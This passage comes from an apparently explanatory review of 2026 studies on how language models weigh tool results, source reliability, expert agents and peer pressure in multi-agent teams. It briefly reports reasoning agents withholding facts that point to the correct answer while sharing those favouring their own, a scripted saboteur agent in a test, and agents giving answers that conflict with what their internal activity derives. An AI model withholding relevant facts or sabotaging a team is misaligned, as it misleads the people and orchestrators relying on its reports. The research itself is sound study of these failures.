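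The difference seems to come mainly from whether models verify the claims. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances. So it could usually detect a false assurance, but an assurance gave it a reason not to verify further. Liu and Gao acknowledge that the difference may also arise because finding a check is easier than establishing that there is none.

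Some models behaved differently. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and Kimi K2.6, which judged most functions unsafe, followed neither kind of false note. But when the researchers tested seven models they had not used before, six followed assurances more than alarms.

The scanner in this study was not better informed than the models, since every false note was about code the model had in front of it. The overtrust is more striking because the model could have checked the notes by reading that code. In the online shop, the equivalent would be an orchestrator that checks a subagent's claim that a setting is wrong but accepts its claim that the log shows nothing unusual. The claim about the log may need checking more, because if it is wrong, nobody will look at the log again.

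The models also undertrusted some notes. In the separate checks, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true warnings but only 2% of the true assurances. Giving two DeepSeek configurations all the true notes raised their accuracy by only about two points. This small gain is weaker evidence of undertrust than the rejected warnings, because notes may add little when a model can read the code itself.

### Right results that models discount

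Undertrust is easiest to see when a tool contradicts a strong expectation. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part, such as an aeroplane's engines, from each of 118 images of familiar objects. They asked ten models that can interpret images whether the part was visible. The models were right at least 93% of the time on the original images, but only 44% to 75% of the time on the edited ones. The researchers then added a simulated report from an object detector, which always correctly stated that it had not found the part. When the models saw this report before answering, they were still right only 58% to 73% of the time.

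Some models did better when they could change their first answer after seeing the detector's report. Qwen 3.5 Plus rose from 48% to 74%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only from 44% to 48%. Researchers also let some models crop the images for a closer look. One model's crop clearly showed an aeroplane without its horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, but the model concluded that its cropping had removed the stabiliser.

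The detector in the main test was never wrong, so a model that always believed it would have scored 100%. Real detectors are much less informative. The same paper tested OWLv2, which at a standard setting failed to find the part in 53% of the original images and in 84% of the edited ones. When OWLv2 finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the part being missing. For a second detector, YOLOE, the ratio was about 1.06 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A model that discounts the perfect detector may be treating it as it should treat an ordinary one. But the model also has the image, and failing to notice that the part is missing is a failure of judgement.

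A model can also undertrust a tool by not calling it. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had models try mathematical problems 1,024 times each to estimate how often they could solve them on their own. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often called no tool on problems they solved less than a fifth of the time, apparently because they thought they had already found the answer.

The same models called tools for problems they could solve unaided. On easy questions, access to tools lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 99.3% to 95.0% and that of Gemini 3 from 98.0% to 86.5%. Part of this drop probably comes from how Zeng and colleagues chose the easy questions. They used how often each model got them right without tools, and some of that success was luck. Still, the models called tools about as often on easy questions as on hard ones, so they were not using tools mainly when they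 needed them.

### Do models weigh the source or the claim?

A model should give a claim more weight if the source is reliable, not just because somebody has made it. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a source names the right one with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Its choice should multiply the odds on the answer it names by

3r/(1 − r).

On a question with four possible answers, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by 27. A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its answer should have no effect. If a source is never right, the answer it gives can be ruled out.

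Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested three small models with hints that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. The models moved towards the suggested answer in each case, most for the professor but nearly as much for the friend and the dog. The researchers also told two of the models how accurate the source was. Both still moved substantially towards its answer when its stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was zero. They did move away from an answer when the hint was that it was wrong, so they could use negative evidence when it was stated explicitly.

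Larger models vary in how they use stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which every hint was wrong, but the prompt described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model followed 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of the hints respectively, and a Claude model followed 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%, so both took the stated reliability into account. Qwen3-32B largely did not, following sources with low and high stated reliability at similar rates. Gemma's 58.6% rate doesn't show that it overtrusts, because a source that really is right 90% of the time usually deserves to be followed.

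Models also trust some kinds of sources more than others. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that they tend to trust a claim more when it comes from a document than from the user. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. An orchestrator makes the same error when it counts one subagent's report twice.

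Models use signs of reliability, but they also respond to plausibility, repetition and the mere fact that somebody has suggested an answer. Few experiments separate these influences well. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, proposes keeping the candidate answers the same while varying the date and origin of the evidence, then counting how often a model switches when it should and how often it switches when it shouldn't. A model that had merely become easier to persuade would switch more often in both cases.

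### Do larger models do better?

Larger models have more correct knowledge to check a wrong result against, but they do not consistently use tools better. In ClashEval, Claude Opus resisted false documents best, while GPT-4o did hardly better than the older GPT-3.5. In the experiment with misleading searches, GPT-4o handled a single bad result much better than Qwen2.5-7B did, but scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B when every result was bad. False assurances about code lowered detection by 13 points in Qwen3.7-max and by 14 in the smaller Qwen3.7-flash.

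More capable models may also rely more on their own knowledge. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* reports that models in the GPT-4o family scored 77% on a measure of this reliance, compared with 38% for Llama models. The comparison covers common-sense questions and school mathematics, which a good model can usually answer alone. The same habit would be harmful if the question were about a date or a file the model hadn't read.

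More reasoning also gives mixed results. GPT-5.2 did no better at spotting missing parts when it reasoned for longer. But in the experiments by Żywot and colleagues, letting the orchestrator plan before acting raised its science score with subagents from 42.4% to 58.6%, while tool calls fell from 72 to 5. Planning may have helped it recognise which questions needed a search, though planning also improved the score when the orchestrator had no tools. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models judge tools better.

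### Whether a warning in the prompt helps

Telling a model to be careful is the simplest remedy, but it does little. Cheng and colleagues added a warning about possible misinformation to their prompts, which reduced the rate of conflict between memory and tools by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Even that reduction may not be an improvement, because two answers can agree and both be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warned agents that tool results might be unreliable, which raised scores on HotpotQA by 1.4 to 5.7 points, far less than misleading results had lowered them. They also noticed that Qwen2.5-7B expressed more doubt in the cases where it went on to fail, so the doubt it expressed did not make it act more cautiously.

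An instruction may work well only on the examples researchers used to choose it. Liu and Gao rewrote the scanner's assurances as claims that the model should verify. On the first set of functions, this raised accuracy when the assurances were false from 64% to 82%. On a fresh set, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note didn't help, because the models did not use the contradiction unless someone asked them to check.

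Separating checking from judging worked better. In one call, a model compared each of the scanner's claims with the code. In a second call, the model that judged the code saw which claims had failed. In a test that Liu and Gao had planned in advance, on 300 new pairs of functions, this method raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% without making it worse at using true notes. Qwen-plus gained only six points, which was not statistically significant. The method also doubles the number of calls.

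This check was possible because the model had the code. If a tool reports something the model cannot see, the model needs a second source, and asking the same tool again can mislead it. A search that returns random pages will usually return different results when repeated, but the faulty calculator gave the same wrong answer every time. Rejecting a bad result helps only if the model has something better to use. Zhang and colleagues had agents discard search results that changed when the agents repeated the query. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by up to 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8, probably because Llama could answer very few of the questions from memory.

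## Does a fact that only one AI agent holds reach the group's decision?

A decision-maker cannot defer to a fact that nobody mentions. Junior hospital staff often keep facts to themselves out of fear, but facts also go unmentioned in groups where nobody has reason to be afraid. Psychologists study this with a group task called a hidden profile. The facts that every member has favour a wrong answer, but the group can find the right one by combining the facts that individual members hold alone.

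Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students to choose between three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In 18 groups of four, every member read everything, and 83% of the groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all of his bad ones. Together, the four members still had all the information, and the researchers had warned them that their descriptions might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose A. Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. In the groups where the information was divided in B's favour, his support rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

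Stasser and Titus attribute this to two biases in what people mention. People tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. A fact is also more likely to come up when more people know it, because any of them can mention it. If each member of a four-person group independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

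Later studies found the same pattern. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups talked much more about shared facts than unshared ones and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. In *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended on how much unshared information they discussed, but not on how much shared information they discussed.

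### Four facts about an evacuation

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for AI agents. In one of them, four agents play the leaders of a village who must evacuate it to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know seven facts. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. West City has hotels with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and North Hill has a school without much privacy. A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like the worst choice. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

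- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, the facts about the river and the dam show that the bridge will flood, and those about the truck and the fire show that the tunnel is impassable. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway. An agent that knows only that a truck was heading for the tunnel has no obvious reason to mention the truck.

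Li and colleagues gave this task and two others to 96 people in groups of four, and to groups of agents running on GPT-4.1. The table shows how many members chose the right answer.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but it gained less from discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between people's performance with partial and with full information, but only 31% of the gap for GPT-4.1.

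Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups whose agents each held only some of the facts reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The researchers looked for tasks in which the shared facts mislead, so these figures do not measure how often groups of agents make wrong decisions in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it with all the facts and rarely solved it with their own share.

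Neither a larger model nor better individual reasoning reliably led to better group decisions. The best groups, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1%, while the same model scored 98.1% when given all the facts. Discussion did not improve the results of groups running on GPT-5 Nano, and the larger GPT-5 versions did not do much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. All these models are at least a generation older than the best ones of late 2026.

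Larger groups did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, and the researchers tested each of the larger sizes on only five tasks. Some decline is to be expected because the group needs a fact from every member. If each agent mentions its own fact 80% of the time, a group of three hears all of them 51% of the time, and a group of seven 21% of the time.

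### Failing to share and failing to ask

A group can fail because a fact never comes up or because nobody draws the right conclusion from it. To find out which, Li and colleagues made each agent put everything it knew into its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they were shared. People find this harder. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants studied their own share of the information and then read a written discussion that included all the facts, but they still hardly ever found the right answer.

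Li and colleagues conclude that agents do not consider what the others might know but have not said. Agents in the weaker groups quickly agreed on a refuge, while those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro remarked when a point was new to them and asked for missing facts. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy on the three original tasks only from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Discussions of 20 rounds gave worse results than discussions of 15. Instructing one agent in four to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. The standard prompt may have made sharing harder, because it asked agents to keep each message to one or two sentences.

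Other experiments suggest that agents also fail to use what they hear. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents actively exchanged information but failed to combine it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in nine models by recording how often a team shared enough facts to settle the question, and how often it then answered correctly. Teams running on the older GPT-4o-mini shared enough facts more often but used them less well. Models that reason at length before answering used the facts better, but tended to share those that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the correct one. Stasser and Titus described the same bias towards one's own preference in people.

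In some settings, more capable models do lose less when information is split between agents. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of a model half of a puzzle each and compared their score with that of one copy that had the whole puzzle. Among eleven models, the weakest lost about half of their score, and stronger models lost less. Successful pairs were more likely to have asked each other specific questions, such as the value at a point only the partner could see. The results may differ from HiddenBench's because the instructions told both agents that each had only part of the puzzle. A capable agent that knows it is missing something can work out what to ask, whereas a HiddenBench agent already has a plausible answer and no sign that anything is missing.

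### Two rounds of facts before a vote

Li and colleagues then tested a short protocol that neither tells the agents that their facts differ nor requires them to reveal everything.

1. In the exchange stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision. It also gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. In the decision stage, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and then votes.

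The table compares this protocol with ordinary discussion, with full disclosure in the first message, and with a version in which an extra agent, the secretary, summarised the discussion after each round. All results are for the same 18 tasks.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two-stage protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
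| Full disclosure at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The protocol also raised the accuracy of a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 4.3% to 74.3%. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a secretary worked almost as well as the protocol, so a clear record of the discussion may have helped that model more than a request for objections.

Asking for a reason against the leading option suits these tasks especially well. The instructions for writing new tasks required the unshared facts to discredit the option that the shared facts favour, so an agent looking for an objection will often find one in the fact that only that agent has. In other tasks, an unshared fact may support the leading option or suggest one that nobody has considered. Asking for an objection would not bring out such a fact, though asking for relevant facts still could.

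### When an orchestrator asks the questions

The agents in HiddenBench are equal in standing and ability, and nobody tells them that their facts differ. An orchestrator is in a better position because it usually knows that its subagents have read different material, having assigned it, and it makes the decision itself instead of having to win a vote. But it may not know what to ask for, and the subagents don't know what it is missing. Subagents also filter their findings before they report, as *Context Cartography* (2026) notes, so one of them may drop a fact that only the orchestrator could have recognised as important.

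Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, tested teams in which a coordinator, much like an orchestrator, questioned the other agents one at a time and then decided. They built problems from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code, and identified a minimal set of facts sufficient for the right decision in each. Across eight models, teams in which each agent held one of the necessary facts succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model that had them all. When the agents had to find their facts in the source documents, success fell by another 19.9 points. A coordinator therefore does not remove the problem. HiddenBench cannot detect the second loss because its agents receive their facts as short statements.

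On 59 financial problems, teams running on two Qwen3 models scored 17.8 points higher when the agents took turns speaking than when a coordinator questioned them. The difference grew to 31.4 points when one agent held all but one of the necessary facts. The coordinator nearly always called on that agent, but sometimes asked about only part of what it knew. When the researchers replaced the questions with "It is your turn to contribute", concentrating most of the facts in one agent no longer increased the difference significantly.

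Very short replies also lost facts. With GPT-5.5 on legal problems, success rose from 55.3% to 78.6% when the limit on each message was raised from 32 to 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain.

When every agent reports everything, irrelevant material can make it harder for the decision-maker to use the facts it needs. HiddenBench hardly shows this problem because its agents have only a few short facts each. In one of Park and colleagues' tests on tax problems, some agents had long documents but none of the necessary facts. All the agents reported at once, and a separate model made the decision. It was right 21.2% of the time when it read all the messages, and 68.9% of the time when the researchers removed those from agents without a necessary fact. The necessary facts reached the model in both cases, but it used them poorly when they were mixed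 with irrelevant material. An orchestrator can't tell in advance which reports are safe to delete, so it has to ask broadly enough to get the unexpected fact without filling its context with irrelevant material.

Training can teach a coordinator to question more agents. Park and colleagues trained a small model as both coordinator and agent, and rewarded it only for good final decisions. On contract problems, the share of cases in which the coordinator questioned every agent rose from 81% to 100%, and its average score rose from 12% to 22%. It also questioned every agent on merger agreements, which were not part of the training, but its score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%, so hearing from every agent was evidently not enough to solve those problems.

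If the orchestrator knows exactly what it needs, a precise question works very well. In Chu and Shen's lookup experiments with smaller tables and a tight limit on message length, two Qwen models answered correctly in all 100 cases when the agent that needed an entry asked for it first. They answered correctly in only 74 cases when the agent with the table had to send entries without knowing which one was needed. But a smaller Gemma model failed to name the entry it needed in 32 of 50 exchanges, even though asking was its only task.

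A subagent can also report something without being asked. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) let subagents pause mid-task and send the orchestrator their status, a request and the tool results that supported it. On GAIA2, a test in which circumstances change while an agent is working, this system completed 55.5% of tasks with subagents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A similar system, in which subagents reported to the orchestrator only after finishing, completed 43.0%. Much of the benefit may have come from giving subagents new tools or instructions in time, rather than from the facts they reported. The method works best for obstacles, which a subagent can recognise for itself. A subagent that sees a supply truck heading for a tunnel has not met an obstacle, so it will probably not report the truck unless somebody asks what is on the road.

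## When AI agents disagree, does the one who knows prevail?

An agent can share the right fact and still fail to convince the others. In HiddenBench, GPT-4.1 agents usually found the right answer once every fact was in the open, but no agent there knew much more than the rest. When one agent is much better informed, the others have to recognise this and defer to it.

### One expert in a team of four

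In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four AI agents three exercises from research on human groups. In one, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. NASA supplied the correct ranking. In another, the team is adrift after a yacht fire, and the US Coast Guard supplied the correct ranking. The third is a student election like Stasser and Titus's, with four candidates to rank.

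One agent, the expert, also received the specialists' explanations of how useful each item is. In the election, the expert instead received all the facts that the others lacked. Every agent first made its own ranking. The agents then discussed their rankings for four rounds, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the team's ranking. The researchers told some teams which agent was the expert.

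A ranking's error is the total number of places by which its items are out of position. Random guessing would give an average error of about 75 for 15 items and 5 for four candidates. The table shows the average errors, with the gap between team and expert in brackets. The gaps are the paper's own percentages, apparently averaged over individual runs, and they can differ greatly from percentages calculated from the average errors. In the election, for example, the team's average error of 6.1 is about 135% worse than the expert's 2.6, but the paper reports a gap of 98.7%.

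| Exercise | Expert alone | Team that did not know who the expert was | Team that knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 15 | 25.1 (78.7% worse) | 25.4 (81.8% worse) |
| Sea | 20 to 21 | 31.8 (55.6% worse) | 30.6 (58.6% worse) |
| Election | about 2.6 | 6.1 (98.7% worse) | 4.6 (73.5% worse) |

Knowing who the expert was made no measurable difference in the Moon and sea scenarios. It helped in the election scenario, where teams that didn't know did worse than random guessing because the facts they all shared were misleading.

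Discussion alone did not cause the errors. When all four agents had the expert information, their error on the Moon was 16.2, close to a single expert's.

The researchers also tried dividing the expert information among the four agents. When they told the team which agent knew about which items, the gap hardly changed in the Moon task (from 113.4% to 110.1%) but fell from 66.0% to 17.3% in the election task. This is a harsher test because it compares the team with a single agent that had all the information, which no team member had.

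### Splitting the difference with an expert

The transcripts suggest that the agents averaged their views when they should have deferred to the expert. In one discussion about the Moon, the expert argued against moving a portable heater up the list, because the team would be on the sunlit side and spacesuits regulate temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points and then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

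Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify what the agents did in each turn. In the Moon task, teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises had larger gaps (a correlation of 0.55), and teams whose non-experts deferred more had smaller ones (−0.44). Gaps were also larger when the expert itself made concessions (0.58). The correlations were similar in the election task but not statistically significant in the sea task. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, since agents may also compromise more when they disagree more at the start.

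Changing the agents' instructions provides better evidence. An automated search for wording that would reduce the error on the Moon task ended with a prompt telling the agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. The error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, though the expert alone did better, at 13.6.

Averaging makes sense when each agent has independent evidence, but the other three had no information that the expert lacked. On the preemption view, the expert's ranking should have replaced theirs, and on the total-evidence view, their own rankings should have counted for very little, so both views favor deferring to the expert in this case. Suppose the heater belongs in 13th place, the expert says so, and the other three put it 5th. The average is 7th, six places too high.

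The rules of the exercise also made it hard for the expert to prevail. It had one vote in four, and as little as one in eight in larger teams, where the gap was wider. In the Moon and sea scenarios, the message naming the expert said only that its ranking was the most accurate, not that it had read the specialists' explanations. These teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

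### Finding the expert or using it

Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using expertise rather than identifying it, because naming the expert helped so little. They also tested teams on standard benchmarks, where no agent received special information but different models did best on different questions. Some of these teams included much stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each question, the researchers defined the expert as a model that had answered correctly on its own or, if none had, the model with the best overall score. A team that always found and followed this expert would reach the upper bound in the table.

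| Benchmark | Best single model | Team that did not know who the expert was | Team that knew | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
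| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |

Naming the expert closed 80% of the gap to the upper bound on SimpleQA, 75% on MATH-500 and 55% on GPQA Diamond, so the larger problem on these three benchmarks was finding the expert. It closed 41% of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam and none on MMLU-Pro, where the larger problem was using the expert once it was named.

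Teams that knew who the expert was fell short by 3.7% to 24.2%, and they beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The paper reports their shortfall as 6.3% to 41.1%, but that range comes from the teams that did not know. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

One likely reason for the contrast with the survival exercises is that agents can compromise on a ranking of 15 items, but have to pick one when choosing between two names or two options. The models also differed, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

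The gains on the benchmarks came from information that nobody has in ordinary use. The researchers needed the correct answers to identify the expert, and their SimpleQA instructions told the agents that the expert's answer was known to be correct. On MATH-500, by contrast, a single sentence calling one agent the relative expert on the topic raised accuracy by 12 points. The MATH-500 team included two weak models, which scored 37.5% and 33.5% alone, so it had a lot to gain from knowing which agent to follow.

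### Why averaging also blunts a saboteur

In another test, one agent was given the worst possible ranking and told to make the team's result worse, but the teams' errors hardly increased. The test had only three runs per condition, and none of the other agents had expert information, so no team had to tell an expert from a saboteur.

If each agent has only a small share of the influence, neither an expert nor a saboteur can move the result far. Suppose three agents rank the heater 5th when it belongs 13th. If the fourth agent is an expert who ranks it 13th, the average moves to 7th. If the fourth is a saboteur who ranks it 1st, the average moves to 4th. If the team copies the fourth agent instead of averaging, it will be exactly right with the expert but 12 places off with the saboteur.

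Compared with averaging, copying therefore reduces the error by six places if the agent is an expert and increases it by three if the agent is a saboteur. In this example, copying is better on average if the agent has more than a one-in-three chance of being an expert. The threshold would be higher if a bad ranking did disproportionate harm. Checking the agent's reasons can make the choice less risky, provided that the team can distinguish good reasons from those that only sound plausible.

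### Giving up a right answer under pressure

Conformity means changing an answer because others disagree, regardless of their reasons. Researchers often study it in multi-agent debates, where agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own answers before a final vote.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran such debates among teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. They tested ten teams on three benchmarks and compared a vote before the debate with a vote after two rounds. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, though many of the changes were small. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was for a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents on general-knowledge questions. Even teams with two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral lost 0.4 to 2.2 points.

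Agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. More capable models were not reliably better at keeping their right answers. In school mathematics, GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, and Mistral, the weakest, were both far less likely than Llama to abandon a right answer.

An agent that disagrees with all the others should often give way if they are equally reliable, so these changes may have been reasonable when the agents made them. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of a problem, because the agents would have done better if they had voted without talking.

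Debate did much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which used logic puzzles. The agents had to work out from the characters' statements which characters were knights, who always tell the truth, which were knaves, who always lie, and which were spies, who may do either. Teams solved 17.3% of the four-character puzzles before debating and 69.3% afterwards. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

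Wrong majorities were still hard to overturn. When an agent started out wrong along with most of its team, it ended up right 34.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Agents that started out right along with most of their team stayed right more than 97% of the time. The low figures measure how often agents recognised a mistake they shared with their teammates, not how often lone dissenters held out. Wu and colleagues found that such corrections, though rare, did the most to raise final accuracy. Letting the agents see each other's confidence scores made no significant difference.

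Debate may have worked better here because an agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements, whereas with a common-sense question it has less to check. But the debate also made each agent reconsider every character, which might have improved its answers even without the other agents.

### Reconsideration, conformity and persuasion

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often agents change their answers without influence from others. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For each agent and each disputed question, the researchers then ran three separate versions of the next round, in which the agent reconsidered alone, saw the others' answers, or saw both their answers and their reasoning.

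The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so a study that counted every change during a debate as conformity would greatly overstate how often agents conform. The rate of change when alone depends on the model and the wording, and ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

Of the answers that agents kept after reconsidering alone, they changed 29.3% to another agent's answer when they saw only the others' answers. They changed a smaller number only when they could also read the others' reasoning. The table shows whether these changes helped.

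| | After seeing answers only | Only after seeing reasoning too |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 349 | 146 |
| Right to wrong | 295 | 166 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 316 | 175 |

The reasoning evidently led agents into errors about as often as it corrected their errors. An agent can be corrected only if another agent has the right answer. In about half the cases where an agent was wrong and had not changed its answer on its own, no other agent had the right answer.

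Hao and colleagues call the changes in the first column "strict conformity". This label covers more than conformity in the usual sense, because another agent's answer is evidence even when it comes without reasons. If four equally good reasoners agree on a different answer, a sensible agent may well adopt it.

It is a clearer sign of conformity when an agent is more easily convinced by a message that has more words but no more evidence. The researchers selected questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates that follow are probably higher than they would be in ordinary debates. They showed GPT-4o one other agent's wrong answer. It adopted this answer 65% of the time when the other agent merely asserted that it was correct, and 78% of the time when the message also included general text that didn't help solve the problem. A plausible but wrong explanation raised the rate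 to 87%. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer 24%, 12% and 37% of the time in these three cases respectively, so the empty text made it more sceptical.

One test suggests that an agent rarely persuades another when it alone has the right answer. Researchers controlled how many of the four other agents answered correctly, and GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time if none did, 14.0% if one did, 61.2% if two did and 89.2% if three did. But these agents were copies of one model with the same information, so nothing distinguished the one that was right, whereas an agent that has read a log can tell the others that it has.

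Debate improved the group's final decision no more than having the agents reconsider alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% of the time after either solitary reconsideration or the full debate, though the debate used 57% more text.

### Too stubborn and too easily shaken

In a debate, an agent rarely knows how reliable the others are. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, removed this uncertainty in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told it another model's answer and how often that model was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The other model was imaginary, so the researchers could decide whether it agreed with Gemma.

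When a model is told the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. Suppose the model is 75% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. If the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 56%, so it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 87.5%. In this case, an ideal reasoner would shift its confidence more after disagreement (19 points) than after agreement (12.5 points). The researchers allowed for this difference and still found that the models gave opposing advice too much weight compared with agreeing advice.

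The models also made the opposite error. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the second prompt displayed its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". The displayed answer contained no new information about the city, but seeing it made the model more confident. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview showed the same bias.

A model can therefore be both stubborn and easily swayed, and which tendency dominates may depend on what is in its context. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) reports a more extreme example, in which three scripted agents all asserted the same wrong answer. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, giving in on 90% when it could see its earlier answer and on 71% when it could not, so neither showing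 nor hiding the earlier answer works for every model.

### Giving in without being persuaded

Ni and Zou mainly wanted to know whether an agent that gives in has changed its mind or only its answer. They used questions that depend on an intermediate fact nobody mentions. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to identify Spain and then Madrid. The scripted agents might all answer "Rome". As the model began its second answer, the researchers examined its internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activity is preparing the model to produce. They checked whether the original intermediate fact, here Spain, ranked among the top 100 words or word fragments more often than an unrelated one.

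In agents that had given in, it did so more often by 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 22 for Qwen3.6-27B, but only 3 for Llama. When the researchers hid the agents' own earlier answers, the difference was 25 to 43 points in all four models. The agents must have been deriving the intermediate fact from the question itself while giving an answer that did not fit that fact.

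This does not show that they privately believed the original answer. A model might automatically work out that the church is in Spain, whatever it then says. Llama's low figure also does not show that the others had persuaded it, because the fact also became hard to detect when a coordinator simply told agents what to answer.

In the two Qwen models, the intermediate fact could still influence the answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened it in agents that had given in, the smaller model returned to its original answer in up to 41% of cases and the larger in up to 19%. Strengthening an unrelated fact did this in only 8% and 9% of cases, respectively. In Gemma and Llama, strengthening the intermediate fact had almost no effect.

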